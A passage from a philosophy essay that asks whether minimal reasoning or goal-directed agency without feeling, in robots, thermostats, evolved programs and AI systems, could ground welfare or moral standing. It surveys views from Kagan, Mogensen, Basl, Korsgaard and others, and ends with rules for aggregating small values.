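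Delon appeals to David Chalmers's Vulcans, imaginary beings named after the *Star Trek* characters. They think, plan and want things without ever feeling pleasure, pain or emotion, yet it still seems wrong to imprison or kill them. But Vulcans are conscious, so the example shows at most that moral status does not require experiences that feel good or bad. Delon also assumes that cars and computers lack moral status, so he does not think every device with a goal is an agent.

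Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, argues that all agents, and only agents, have moral status, but also that all agents have feelings and everything with feelings is an agent. He understands agency as the capacity for intentional action. He argues that a being that feels pleasure must have desires, because on the most common accounts a sensation is pleasant only if it satisfies a desire for something for its own sake. Desires combine with beliefs, or with something simpler such as a mental map, to form reasons for acting, which the being does not have to think about.

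In the other direction, Wilcox argues that an agent must want at least one thing for its own sake. Someone with no desire for food, for example, won't be motivated to open the fridge to get it. According to the same accounts of pleasure, satisfying a desire for something for its own sake produces pleasant feelings, so Wilcox concludes that every agent can feel.

This last step is doubtful. An account of pleasure describes what happens when a being that can feel gets what it wants. It doesn't show that whatever has a desire can feel, which is what we would need to know about the robot. Wilcox could reply that the robot has no desires. He holds that something without motivation is no more an agent than a lily growing towards the light, however complex its behaviour. Wilcox (2017), in *The Agency Account of Moral Status*, had already included consciousness among the things agency involves. On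 his account, then, the robot either enjoys reaching its target or does not really want to reach it, and the second is far more likely.

### The thermostat problem

On the thin account of desire, the argument applies to much more than robots. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, object that Dennett was willing to credit even a thermostat with a belief and a simple desire; if that is all a desire is, thermostats have welfare.

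Suppose the heater breaks and the room stays at 15 degrees all winter, well below the thermostat's setting. On the thin account, this is very bad for the thermostat. Its owner could help it by repairing the heater, or by turning the dial down to 15 so that its goal is fully met. It is hard to believe that either would be a kindness to the thermostat. Brouwer and van der Deijl raise the same problem about plants, which grow towards better conditions and send one another signals. Kagan explicitly denies that plants have standing.

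Desire theorists already restrict which desires count, for reasons that have nothing to do with machines. Many exclude desires for things that one wants only as a means, but the thermostat does not want warmth as a means to anything. Some also exclude desires that are not about oneself, since a stranger's recovery does not benefit everyone who hopes for it. This would exclude the thermostat, whose goal concerns the room. But a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low has a goal that concerns itself, and it seems no better a candidate for welfare. (Whether a device has interests just because it has a function is a separate question.)

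Kagan suggested to Brouwer and van der Deijl that real beliefs and desires might require more complex representations and more varied responses to circumstances. HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, would then have them, but thermostats and plants would not. Brouwer and van der Deijl doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between levels of complexity. They conclude that Kagan must either treat agency as purely a matter of behaviour, in which case too many things have it, or make it rich enough to matter morally, in which case only sentient beings have it.

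The definition of minimal reasoning excludes an old mechanical thermostat, which has only one state and one response, so Kagan could use it to draw the line he needs. But it is hard to see why combining two pieces of information should make a goal start to matter to whatever has it. Kagan could instead require feeling, require a much richer kind of agency, or accept that thermostats have a little welfare.

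### Requiring feeling

Brouwer and van der Deijl think that caring about something, in the morally relevant sense, involves an *experience* of caring. L. W. Sumner and Chris Heathwood reached a related restriction by thinking about people. They distinguish two senses of wanting something: being moved to bring it about, and finding it attractive or looking forward to it. Someone who leaves the last slice of pizza out of politeness does what she wants in the first sense, but she still gives up something that would have been good for her. This suggests that only the second kind of wanting bears on welfare.

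Mogensen takes the second kind to involve a positive *affective* state, such as an emotion, or at least a disposition to have one. This excludes thermostats and companies, but he argues that it may not exclude everything that lacks consciousness, because affect can perhaps be unconscious. For example, a driver who has lost control of a car may realise how frightened he was only when he notices how far his fingernails have dug into the steering wheel. In experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to be aware of them. The faces affected how much of a drink thirsty people poured and drank, but not how people said they felt. Critics suspect that the faces caused conscious feelings too slight or too brief to report.

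Mogensen also cites evidence of emotion-like states in fruit flies. When a predator-like shadow passed overhead repeatedly, the flies moved and hopped more with each pass, and then took tens of seconds to calm down. A very simple program could behave similarly. Suppose the robot stores a number called "alarm", reduces it by a tenth every second, and adds 1 whenever a shadow passes. Five shadows a second apart raise the number to about 4.1, and after twenty seconds without shadows it falls to about 0.5. If the robot drives faster when the number is higher, its behaviour builds up and fades much as the flies' did, but this is no reason to think that it is afraid.

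The evidence about flies is better than the evidence about the robot. Diazepam, a drug that reduces anxiety in people, also makes flies more willing to explore open spaces, which suggests that flies and people share a mechanism. The robot's number has no such connection to human fear. But if we defined affect by patterns of behaviour and allowed it to be unconscious, we would have the thermostat problem again, this time about emotions. Requiring *conscious* feeling avoids this problem, but requiring affect does so only if we have a theory of what makes a state affective.

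According to many theories, emotions involve registering changes in one's own body. Mogensen notes that this would be an obstacle for language models, which usually have no body. It would be less of an obstacle for a robot that measures its battery charge and motor temperature, although such measurements are not enough for emotion. Mogensen also worries that these theories may describe only how emotions arise in animals, not what anything must have to have them.

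### Requiring autonomy

Another reply is to look for moral standing that does not depend on welfare. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) imagines an agent called Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what is worth doing, judges this fairly accurately, and acts on her judgements, and no one has implanted her values. But she has no emotions, pleasures or pains. Mogensen argues that nothing can benefit or harm her, because what is good for someone has to resonate with them, and nothing resonates with Artemis.

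Mogensen argues that we can still wrong her, because we owe others respect for their choices as well as concern for their welfare. For example, it is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even if the meat would do her good and she avoids it for moral reasons rather than for her own sake. He also agrees with Chalmers that it would be monstrous to kill any number of Vulcans for a trivial benefit to a sentient being, such as giving a hamster a berry.

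Autonomy matters in practice mainly as a reason not to interfere. Someone who needs money for food has a claim on our help that someone who wants to give money to his church does not have, even if he cares more about the church. So if Artemis has no welfare, we may have a duty to let her pursue her projects but little duty to help her.

Artemis's case is good evidence that reasoning can matter without good or bad feelings, but her reasoning is far from minimal. Unlike the scent-tracking robot, she can judge whether her goals are worth pursuing, the ability that Regan and Korsgaard also thought crucial. Mogensen claims only that autonomy is sufficient for moral standing, so his argument for Artemis gives us no reason to grant the robot standing, but it doesn't show that the robot lacks it.

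It is also unclear whether Artemis could lack consciousness. On some theories, a mental state is conscious if it is available throughout the mind, or if the mind represents that state to itself, and a being that governs itself may need to be organised in one of these ways. Mogensen is also inclined to think that perception justifies beliefs only through conscious experience. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, can guess correctly about objects they have no experience of seeing, yet they do not seem justified in believing the objects are there. If he is right, the robot's readings would not justify any beliefs, however reliably it found its target. And if autonomy requires justified beliefs, Artemis must be conscious.

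### Accepting that thermostats have welfare

Mogensen reports that Gwen Bradford, like Kagan, accepts that some welfare subjects may be unconscious. He also cites her when raising the worry that excluding unconscious subjects resembles prejudice, because we would then count the same event as important when it happens to a conscious being and as unimportant otherwise. Neither Bradford's argument nor Kagan's is meant to show that thermostats have welfare. But someone who wanted to keep the thin account of desire could say that a thermostat has welfare, but so little that we can ignore it.

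The thin account doesn't explain why the amount would be small, though. The thermostat's only desire goes unfulfilled all winter. If we measure welfare by the share of a being's desires that are fulfilled, the thermostat is as badly off as anything could be. We could follow Kagan in multiplying welfare by moral status, and give thermostats a status close to zero. But that low status would have to reflect capacities they lack, and a being might need those capacities to have welfare at all.

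A tiny amount of welfare is also different from a tiny chance of welfare. Ladak gives an example in which we are 70% confident that only sentient beings count and 30% confident that some non-sentient beings do too. If only sentient beings count, damaging an unfeeling AI has a value of 1 and sparing it has a value of −1. If the AI also counts, damaging it has a value of −10 and sparing it has a value of 0. The expected value of damaging it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3, and that of sparing it is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.7, so we should spare it. With these values, sparing the AI is better whenever the chance that it counts exceeds one in six. Someone who is almost certain that thermostats do not count can ignore them without supposing that they have a tiny amount of welfare.

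### The case for sentientism

Sentientists have a simple explanation for why thermostats, plants and stones do not count. Peter Singer wrote that a stone has no interest in not being kicked along the road, because it cannot suffer, but a mouse has an interest in not being tormented. David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum argue that morally relevant interests concern how things go from a being's own point of view, and that this requires sentience. Brouwer and van der Deijl say similarly that if there is nothing it is like to be the mother among Kagan's alien robots, her pleading is only behaviour. They suggest that anyone moved by it is in a sense fooled.

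Kagan replies to Singer that a stone lacks goals as well as feelings. Ladak repeats this reply, which also works against Garthoff's examples of pianos and hurricanes. Oscar Horta offers a better case, in which someone meets a stranger and hopes he will become a doctor. If fulfilled preferences were good in themselves, the stranger's success ten years later would benefit her even if she never heard of it, and Horta finds this implausible. Ladak replies with the case of a person whose partner is unfaithful, which seems bad for her even if she never finds out and it never affects her experience.

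But the person whose partner deceives her is able to feel, so her case shows only that something can be bad for such a person without her feeling it. It doesn't show that anything can be bad for a being that never feels. A sentientist can say that sentience makes someone a welfare subject, and that unfelt events can then be good or bad for her. Mogensen mentions this position but sets it aside. It is probably the best form of sentientism, since it explains why deception can harm the unknowing partner while nothing can harm a thermostat. Sentientists still have to answer the charge of prejudice. The obvious answer is that without feeling there is nobody for whom an event could be bad, but Kagan denies this.

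Vulcans are a more serious problem, because they have a point of view but no good or bad feelings. One response is to count more kinds of experience as relevant. Roelofs proposes that standing requires consciousness that can give a being reasons to act, whether or not it feels good or bad. Brouwer and van der Deijl likewise think that an experience of longing can matter without being pleasant or unpleasant. On these views, Vulcans count and the robot still does not, unless it is conscious.

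Ladak reviews nine criteria that philosophers have proposed for moral standing: sentience, consciousness, cognition, life, information, social relations, behaviour, potential and membership of a class. Ladak chooses among them using Kagan's test of whether a being has interests that matter to it. A being that only sees colours has no interests. A plant may have goals, but there is probably no subject to whom they could matter. A Vulcan passes the test because it has goals and is conscious.

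Ladak is unsure whether anything could matter to Kagan's alien robots, but concludes that unconscious beings with sufficiently complex preferences plausibly have standing. This seems too generous. If plants fail the test because there is no subject, rather than because their goals are too simple, more complex goals would not help unless complexity produced a subject. Ladak also points out that a chess program can have the goal of winning without feeling anything about winning or losing.

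### Four beings compared

Comparing four cases helps separate the contributions of feeling and reasoning. A chimpanzee choosing between cups both feels and reasons. An imaginary sea creature feels pain but cannot act or draw any conclusion. The robot reasons but, we assume, feels nothing. The mechanical thermostat neither feels nor reasons. The table shows which of them would have welfare on three views.

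| Being | Welfare requires sentience | Welfare from thin desires | Welfare from desires or aversions with affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee (feels and reasons) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sea creature (only feels) | Yes | No | Probably |
| Robot (only reasons) | No | Yes | No, if it has no affect |
| Thermostat (neither) | No | Yes | No |

By itself, the thin account gives the wrong answer about the sea creature, which suffers but has no disposition to act. Kagan can avoid this mistake because he also counts sentience as sufficient for standing. (Brouwer and van der Deijl describe him as making agency necessary too, but both Sebo and Ladak report that sentience alone is enough.)

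The thin account also treats the robot and the thermostat alike, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to show that reasoning matters. On that account, welfare comes from having a goal and reaching it, and reasoning only improves the chances of success. So even if the argument from welfare works, it does not show that reasoning has any value beyond its usefulness. Delon's claim that exercising agency is itself good for an agent would show this, but that claim needs separate support.

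Judgements about the four beings suggest that feeling matters much more than reasoning. Giving a thermostat-like system the sea creature's pain seems to make an enormous moral difference, while giving it the robot's reasoning seems to make little or none. If we switched off the robot just before it worked out which way to go, and the thermostat just before it turned on the heater, it is hard to see how the robot would lose more. Reasoning does seem to affect the chimpanzee's welfare, however, because a chimpanzee that has worked out where the grape is can look forward to it, and can be disappointed if the grape isn't there.

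If these judgements are right, reasoning contributes to welfare only in combination with feeling, as in Moore's organic unities. But like Moore's isolation test, these judgements cannot rule out that reasoning alone contributes an amount too small for intuition to detect.

### Why animals cannot settle the question

To learn whether reasoning alone gives a being interests, we would need to compare beings that feel nothing but differ in how they reason. If Wilcox is right that agency and feeling always occur together, no animal can provide this comparison. Our conviction that chimpanzees have interests is then equally compatible with feeling being the source of interests, agency being the source, or both being necessary.

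Even if Wilcox is wrong in general, pursuing goals and feeling may occur together in all animals for evolutionary reasons. Ladak suggests that satisfying a preference feels good to animals because this feeling encouraged their ancestors to pursue goals that helped them survive and reproduce. An insect that reasoned without feeling would be an exception. But it is unclear from the experiments whether bumblebees reason, and nobody knows how to establish that they feel nothing.

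The example of the newborn baby in pain showed that reasoning is not necessary for having interests. No animal or infant can show whether it is sufficient, which is why so much of the debate relies on imaginary robots and Vulcans. Short programs are real and very probably lack feeling, but they also lack most of what makes agency impressive, so a defender of agency can say that they are too simple to be a fair test. A more sophisticated program would be a better test, but we would be less sure that it felt nothing.

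### Artificial systems in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on the standing of artificial systems still treats sentience as the main question. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, find this assumption on both sides of the debate. The AI company Anthropic started a research programme on the welfare of its models in 2025, and a typical concern in such work is that training or use might cause the models bad experiences. Anil Seth, a sceptic, argued that year that consciousness depends on biological mechanisms and that computation alone does not produce it.

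A growing number of philosophers reject the shared assumption. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that Bradley and Saad (2025) find it plausible that AI systems could have moral standing without being capable of consciousness. (This is not the Bradley who distinguished Moorean from Kantian value.) Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that leading theories of well-being and of mental states together imply that some AI systems may have well-being without consciousness. Keeling and Street (2026) survey several possible grounds for the welfare of AI systems, including consciousness, agency and relationships.

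Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system with no experience could be a person. They rely on John Rawls's view that people are free and equal citizens because they have two "moral powers". One is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and be moved by them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of what is good. Rawls wanted an account that citizens could accept whatever their religion or philosophy, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that requiring sentience would make it depend on the kind of dispute he tried to avoid.

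One could respond by adding the requirement anyway, abandoning Rawls's account, or giving artificial persons the same rights as human ones. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively prefer to accept artificial persons but rethink what different kinds of persons would owe one another, since an artificial person might need very different things to continue existing. They do not think that any current AI system has the two powers, or that future systems will develop them spontaneously. In their view, a language model by itself is not a candidate, because the powers belong to something that lasts, with memory and stable commitments.

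The scent-tracking robot falls far short of this standard because it cannot revise its goal and has no idea of fair cooperation. It is also less autonomous than Artemis, and very probably lacks the complexity that Kagan and Ladak have in mind. The more general claim that an AI system could have standing without consciousness does little to show that the robot has standing, because it leaves open how much agency would be enough.

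The robot may still have interests. Dogs are not persons in Rawls's sense either, and they have moral standing. But dogs feel things. If the robot feels nothing, the argument for giving it a lesser kind of standing has to depend on the thin account of desire, which supports giving the same standing to the thermostat.

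## Purposes, functions and the value of artefacts

A thermostat has a purpose whether or not it wants anything. Its makers put in a contact to turn on the heater when the room is cold, and dust on the contact is bad for the thermostat in the everyday sense that rust is bad for a knife. If "bad for" has its full meaning here, artefacts, including the scent-tracking robot, have interests without having desires. An artefact might also have value unrelated to interests, as an heirloom does. The defence of minimal reasoning depends on whether an artefact could have either kind of value *because* it reasons.

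### Functional good and final good

Korsgaard denies that things can be bad for a knife in the way they can be bad for a dog. She bases this on a theory derived from Aristotle, which she presents in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) and summarises in *Précis of Fellow Creatures* (2022). On this theory, a thing with a function is in good condition when it can perform that function well. Whatever promotes or maintains that condition is a *functional* good for the thing, as a whetstone is for a knife. A *final* good, by contrast, is worth having for its own sake.

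Korsgaard argues in *Animal Selves and the Good* that final goods came into the world with animals. A whetstone cannot be good from a knife's point of view, because a knife has none. A plant's function is to stay alive and reproduce, and unlike a knife, it maintains itself. An animal maintains itself by perceiving the world and acting on what it perceives. For perception to guide it well, food has to attract it and danger has to repel it, so the things that are functionally good for the animal become the things it pursues.

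Plants are an awkward case for Korsgaard's view. In a footnote to *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, Korsgaard (2012) says that riding the brakes is bad for a car only because of what people want from cars, whereas rain is good for weeds regardless of human purposes. *Animal Selves and the Good* considers the objection that evolution has no purposes, and that organisms which age and die can hardly have the function of maintaining themselves. Korsgaard replies that functions exist from a point of view. A thirsty animal experiences water as good and does not seek out old age, so water is part of its good and ageing is not. This reply works for animals, but a plant has no point of view, so its function seems to exist only from ours, as the car's does.

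The robot poses a different problem. If we program it to drive to a charger whenever its battery runs low, it represents its surroundings and acts to keep itself working, but it goes to the charger only because a number has fallen below a threshold. So it seems that a system can guide itself without finding anything attractive. Korsgaard also imagines a dim fish that keeps biting at a piece of tinsel and a smarter one that stops as soon as it perceives that the tinsel is inedible. Only the smarter fish was clearly trying to get food. A robot that leaves a path when a new reading counts against that path resembles the smarter fish.

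The robot still lacks a conscious self, which Korsgaard thinks anything with a final good must have. On this view, reasoning does not by itself give a system a final good, but it may add to the good of a creature that already has one. Korsgaard holds that selves are more or less unified, partly according to how well a creature connects different things it knows about its surroundings. She also holds that some things can be both better and worse for a more unified self. A dog that finds no scent on two paths and connects this with the hare being on the third is slightly more unified in this respect than a dog that only follows a scent.

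### If maples have interests, so do machines

Many environmental philosophers think that a thing can have interests without a point of view. Acid is bad for a maple tree, they argue, even if nobody cares about the maple. John Basl, in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, argues that anyone who accepts this should say the same about machines. He distinguishes *psychological interests*, which require attitudes such as liking or wanting, from *teleo interests*, which require only that a thing be organised towards certain ends. The argument has four steps:

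1. The purpose of a heart is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. A maple's leaves have a purpose for the same kind of reason.
2. Something whose parts have purposes in this way has ends. The maple's are survival and reproduction.
3. Whatever serves a thing's ends is good for it, and whatever frustrates them is bad for it.
4. The parts of a machine are also there because of what they do, so machines have ends too.

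Basl, who developed the argument further with Ronald Sandler, concludes that if organisms without feelings have teleo interests, machines have them too. One can therefore avoid attributing interests to machines by denying that maples have them. But anyone who thinks maples have interests has to accept that thermos flasks, chairs and bombs do too, unless they can find a relevant difference.

The argument relies on an *etiological* account of purpose, on which a part's purpose depends on its causal history. Christopher Boorse raised a well-known objection to such accounts in 1976. In his example, a scientist notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine, but the gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The break is still there because it releases gas, yet releasing gas is not its purpose. Defenders can answer that a part's purpose depends on why it came to exist, not on why it has lasted.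 The same answer applies to a programming fault that persists because it happens to delete error reports, so nobody notices and removes it.

A flower that formed by pure chance is a harder case for the account. Even if it matched a wild flower molecule for molecule, grew in the same sunlight and wilted in the same drought, it would have no history of selection, so according to the account it would have no ends and nothing would be good or bad for it. Likewise, if random disk errors produced the exclusion program, it would delete the same letters as the programmer's version, but only the programmer's version would have interests. These interests depend on where a thing came from, not on reasoning.

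### Whose purposes are they?

Basl argues that a thing can have interests even if its ends depend on someone else. He is responding to the obvious objection that a machine's ends really belong to its makers. This could mean that the machine exists only because someone wanted to use it, or that we can't explain its ends without mentioning someone else's intentions. Basl argues that neither prevents a thing from having interests. Farmers plant corn for human use, but a drought is still bad for the corn after they have abandoned the field. A child whose parents influenced her choice of career still benefits from a promotion.

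The child is a poor comparison, because she has made the ambition her own and would be disappointed to fail. The corn is a better one, but its ancestors had ends before anyone farmed them. Traits that breeders wanted but that harm the organism can help show whether human choices can give it ends of its own. Breeders gave bulldogs flat faces because buyers liked the look. If human selection creates purposes in the same way as natural selection, the flat face serves one of the bulldog's ends, even though it harms the dog by making breathing difficult. Growers similarly chose bananas without seeds, which cannot reproduce in the ordinary way.

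Basl could answer that such organisms have conflicting ends, and that breathing is the more important one for a bulldog. But we can't rank a thing's ends from its history of selection. With a simple artefact, we have nothing to weigh against its makers' choice of end. A bomb's end is to explode, so exploding would be good for it.

The bomb example suggests a different reply, based on self-maintenance. Organisms work largely to keep themselves going, and most artefacts do not. This explains why it sounds absurd to say that the bomb benefits from exploding, but it doesn't separate organisms neatly from machines, because some machines also maintain themselves. A computer speeds up its fan when it gets hot and isolates files that may contain viruses, and the robot drives to its charger.

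### Programs that nobody designed

We can test the appeal to makers on programs produced by simulated evolution, since nobody chooses their parts. The lever program, for example, corrects its estimates by a tenth of each error. Instead of choosing that fraction, a programmer could make 100 copies with random fractions, let each copy pull the levers 1,000 times, delete the 50 that earn least and replace them with slightly altered copies of the others. After many rounds, most of the surviving programs might correct by about a twentieth. They have this fraction because it helped their ancestors earn more, much as flowers have nectar because it attracted pollinators. But the programmer chose to keep the programs that earned most, as a dog breeder chooses which dogs to breed.

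The biologist Thomas Ray removed even this decision in a system called Tierra, which he began running in 1990. Programs copied themselves within a computer's memory, random changes altered some of the copies, and when the memory filled up, a routine deleted mainly old and faulty programs. Ray gave the programs no task. His first program was 80 instructions long, but programs of 45 instructions soon appeared. These were parasites, which could not copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying instructions. Ray wrote the rules, but he did not design the parasites or want them for any use.

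If selection without a designer gives a thing interests, the parasites have interests and a thermostat does not. *Nonhuman Value*, a survey by Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022), discusses "conation", a living thing's inclination to continue and enhance its own existence. The parasites at least behave as though they have this inclination, but the survey leaves open whether any computational life form does.

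This does not help a defender of minimal reasoning, because the parasites only copy themselves and need not draw any conclusions. Suppose a system like Ray's produced a program identical to the exclusion program. The evolved program would have interests and the hand-written one would not, although both would produce the same letter from the same messages. The evolved program might also have a better claim to reason, if its letters had come to stand for something through selection. Even so, its interests would come from its history of selection, and a parasite with a similar history would have interests without reasoning at all.

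### Basl on current machines

Basl thinks that machines may have interests, but he concludes that for practical purposes we need not care about those of current machines, such as chess computers, missile guidance systems, IBM's question-answering system Watson and Apple's voice assistant Siri. He sees no evidence that these are conscious or have attitudes, and programming Siri to say it dislikes something would not provide any.

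Basl also considers whether having concepts could be enough for psychological interests. A self-driving car might have something like the concept of a stop sign, since it can reliably identify stop signs. But if the car were only a simulation that took itself to be a real car, and it had no attitudes, Basl finds it unnatural to say that it would be worse off for being mistaken. It seems the simulated car could reason very well about its imaginary road and still not be harmed by being wrong about everything.

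Some readers may be unsure whether machines have attitudes. Basl replies that even if a computer did have preferences, nobody could know whether it enjoyed running its program or hated it, and we are not to blame for ignoring wishes we could not discover. The reply is less persuasive for complex systems, where more research might reveal something about their preferences. It is unnecessary for the exclusion program, since the code contains nothing like a preference.

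That leaves teleo interests, which rarely conflict with ours because using a machine for its intended purpose usually serves its ends. Basl argues that psychological interests take priority when the two do conflict. Someone who does not want children may have an operation that stops her reproductive organs from working, even though this frustrates their ends. Basl then imagines biologists who grow a million trees and destroy them to learn about the origins of plant life. He thinks this would be permissible if it did no other harm, and that we may therefore recycle our computers "with impunity".

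Curiosity could outweigh a million trees even if each tree counted a little, so the example does not show that trees count for nothing. If their weights add up, a large enough number of trees would outweigh any given amount of curiosity. The conclusion that no number of machines would ever matter requires either that teleo interests count for nothing or that no amount of them can outweigh psychological interests. Basl admits that his argument does not cover the destruction of trees or machines for no good reason, and that he has no further argument for anyone who thinks the experiment is wrong.

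On this account, the robot's ability to rule out paths serves the robot's ends, just as the lid of a thermos flask serves the flask's end of keeping coffee hot. Bad reasoning is bad for the robot in the same way that a cracked lid is bad for the flask. So even if Basl is right that machines have interests, their reasoning is good for them only as a means.

### Worth in everything

Luciano Floridi, who reconstructed Philo's objection to Chrysippus, also proposed a theory in which artefacts have worth whatever their functions. In his *information ethics*, everything that exists is an information object, roughly a bundle of data and the ways it can behave. Every object has a minimal worth, which other moral claims can override. Owe and colleagues summarise his argument as saying that everything holds information, and that there may be no good reason to deny intrinsic value to anything that does.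 Floridi calls for protecting and expanding the information in the universe.

On this theory, the exclusion program has worth, but so do a file of the same length filled with random letters and the wall behind Searle. The program also had its worth before anyone ran it. A defender of minimal reasoning should therefore not rely on Floridi's theory, since it makes reasoning irrelevant to whether something has worth.

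Reasoning might still give an object more than the minimum value. Owe and colleagues, who call theories of this type "omnism", report that Scott Davison gives more value to more complex objects and that Freya Mathews considers both complexity and interconnectedness. But complexity is not a measure of reasoning. Adding fifty pointless lines to the exclusion program would make it more complex without improving its inference, and a thunderstorm is more complex than either version but does not reason.

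The amount of information in an object is no better as a measure of its value. Engineers measure information by how hard the next symbol is to predict. If each character could equally be any of 26 letters or a space, 200 random characters would contain about 950 bits. The same length of readable code contains much less, because a reader can often guess what comes next. On this measure, the random file would be worth more than the program, even if the program could reason. Floridi doesn't mean information in this sense, so this is no objection to his own theory, but anyone who values objects by their information has to specify what they are measuring.

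The survey by Owe and colleagues sorts object-based theories into the categories "everything", life, wellbeing, species, ecosystems, diversity and aesthetic quality. Floridi's theory belongs under "everything", and Basl's argument fits under life or wellbeing. Owe and colleagues note that if good functioning counts as wellbeing, a wide range of artefacts may have some. The survey also covers subject-based theories, which start from what moral subjects value. Korsgaard's theory is hard to place because it holds that everything good is good for some creature, but that the creature's opinion doesn't settle what is good for it. Reasoning has no category of its own. Owe and colleagues mention that people sometimes propose intelligence as intrinsically valuable, but they do not cover it.

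### Lincoln's pen and Diana's dress

An artefact could have value for its own sake without having interests, and without everything else having such value too. *The Nature of Value* (2002) argues that three kinds of ethical theory can attribute intrinsic value to things that are neither rational nor sentient, such as ecosystems, and that two of them can do so without claiming that ecosystems have wellbeing. One of these two bases a thing's value on which attitudes towards it are rational. This approach suits objects that people treasure for their history.

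Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen use a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. A perfect copy of either would lack its special value, so that value does not depend only on the object's internal properties. But people do not value the pen as a tool for writing.

A convincing replica of Lincoln's pen would remind museum visitors of emancipation just as well, yet they would still feel cheated if they found out, which suggests that the pen is not only a means of remembering. Another objection is that the *fact* that the dress still exists has value, not the dress. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that we want the dress to survive because we value the dress, not the other way around. If Lincoln's pen is good for its own sake only because people take an interest in it, as Korsgaard's frying pan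 might be, it would stop being valuable once nobody cared about it, whereas its value could outlast that interest if the pen *merits* it.

Reasoning could be part of the history that makes an artefact precious, but that wouldn't show that the reasoning has value in itself. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw presented the Logic Theorist, a program that went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the logical foundations of mathematics. An original printout of one of its proofs would deserve a place in a museum because of the reasoning that produced it. This is probably the clearest case of an artefact whose reasoning gives it value beyond its use. But running the same program today would produce the same proofs, and nobody would treasure the new printout. The original is precious because of the part it played in human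 history.

### A pocket calculator

Suppose an astronomer used a pocket calculator in 1975 to work out the orbit of a new comet. It multiplied 12 by 34 by adding 12 four times to get 48, moving the 12 one place to the left to make 120, adding that three times and displaying 408. The calculator still works and now lies in a desk at the observatory. It could have value in four ways:

| Possible value | What it depends on | What would destroy it | What would not affect it |
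|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Someone needs to do sums with it | Everyone starts using something better | Someone swaps it for an identical calculator |
| Functional good | Its keys, chip and battery contacts work | A battery leaks and corrodes the contacts | Nobody ever uses it again |
| Historical value | The astronomer used it to work out the orbit | Someone melts it down | The battery leaks |
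| Supposed value of its calculating | It is carrying out a calculation | Someone switches it off | Nobody reads the answer |

An object can have one of these values without another. If a thief replaces the calculator with an identical one, the observatory loses only the historical value. If a museum removes the battery and puts the calculator in a glass case, it preserves the historical value and protects the contacts from corrosion, but the calculator no longer does sums. If letters show that the astronomer used a different calculator, this one never had the historical value, although the object itself has not changed.

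Korsgaard would say that a calculator's functional good matters only because people have purposes for it. Basl would accept that a leaking battery is bad for the calculator itself, but he thinks we may ignore this in practice. Neither philosopher treats calculating as good apart from the ends it serves.

To judge the calculating apart from the calculator's history and usefulness, we can set a new programmable calculator to multiply 12 by 34 repeatedly in a locked drawer until its battery runs out, with nobody ever seeing the answers. A faulty calculator in the next drawer does the same multiplication, but at the first stage it adds 12 three times instead of four, so it gets 36 + 360 = 396 instead of 408. If correct calculation is good in itself, what happens in the first drawer is better than what happens in the second.

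But 396 is a mistake only because people built both machines to multiply. Nothing inside the second machine makes 408 the right answer, just as nothing inside the computer with the faulty chip made it wrong to delete letters in pairs. The digits also have only derived content. The first calculator works better, but that is a difference in functional good, and there seems to be no other difference that the supposed value of calculating could explain.

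The same argument does not work as well against the robot. Its readings plausibly have a meaning of their own, so when it rules out the right path on a cold day, it is wrong about where its target went, whatever its builder wanted. Its correct and incorrect inferences therefore differ in more than how well they serve someone's purpose. For anyone who thinks that reasoning has value in itself, that difference is a better starting point than the calculator.

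## How much minimal reasoning would count and what would be owed to simple programs

Suppose the robot's inference, or even the exclusion program's, has a little fundamental value. One such inference would hardly affect any decision. But a data centre could run the exclusion program more times in a day than there have ever been people, so the practical question is how the value of so many inferences adds up.

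### Four rules for adding up

Let s stand for how sophisticated a reasoner is, with a person at s = 1. The other numbers in this example are invented. Each exclusion program has s = one billionth, and a trillion of them are running. (Nobody has a scale that covers both people and programs, though Hurka's measures of extent and organisation suggest what one might include.)

| Rule | Value of the trillion programs, in persons | Main cost |
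|---|---|---|
| Proportional: value equals s | 1,000 | Enough programs outweigh any number of people |
| Zero below a threshold, here s = 0.001 | 0 | The line is arbitrary |
| Positive, but with a bounded total, here 0.5 | Just under 0.5 | Large numbers hardly matter |
| Ranked: no amount of the lower outweighs the higher | More than 0, but less than one person | There is a break between near neighbours |

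The proportional rule matches how people usually add up goods. In *Value Superiority* (2015), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give the example of someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but would probably change her mind if offered enough extra days in Copenhagen. In the same way, a billion programs would equal one person. But this result depends entirely on the invented value of s. If s were one trillionth, all the programs together would be worth one person instead of a thousand, and nothing in the code supports either figure.

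In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) suppose that we owe beings concern in proportion to their capacity for pleasure and pain, and that an insect has at least a millionth of a human being's capacity. There are about ten million trillion insects, so together they would count for at least as much as ten trillion people, over a thousand times the human population. The title of Sebo's *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023) alludes to Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

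Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong do not say whether we should put insects first or reject the principle because that result is absurd. Rejecting the principle is easier in the case of the exclusion program. Insects may suffer, whereas the only thing in the program's favour is the value we were using the argument to measure.

### Thresholds and degrees

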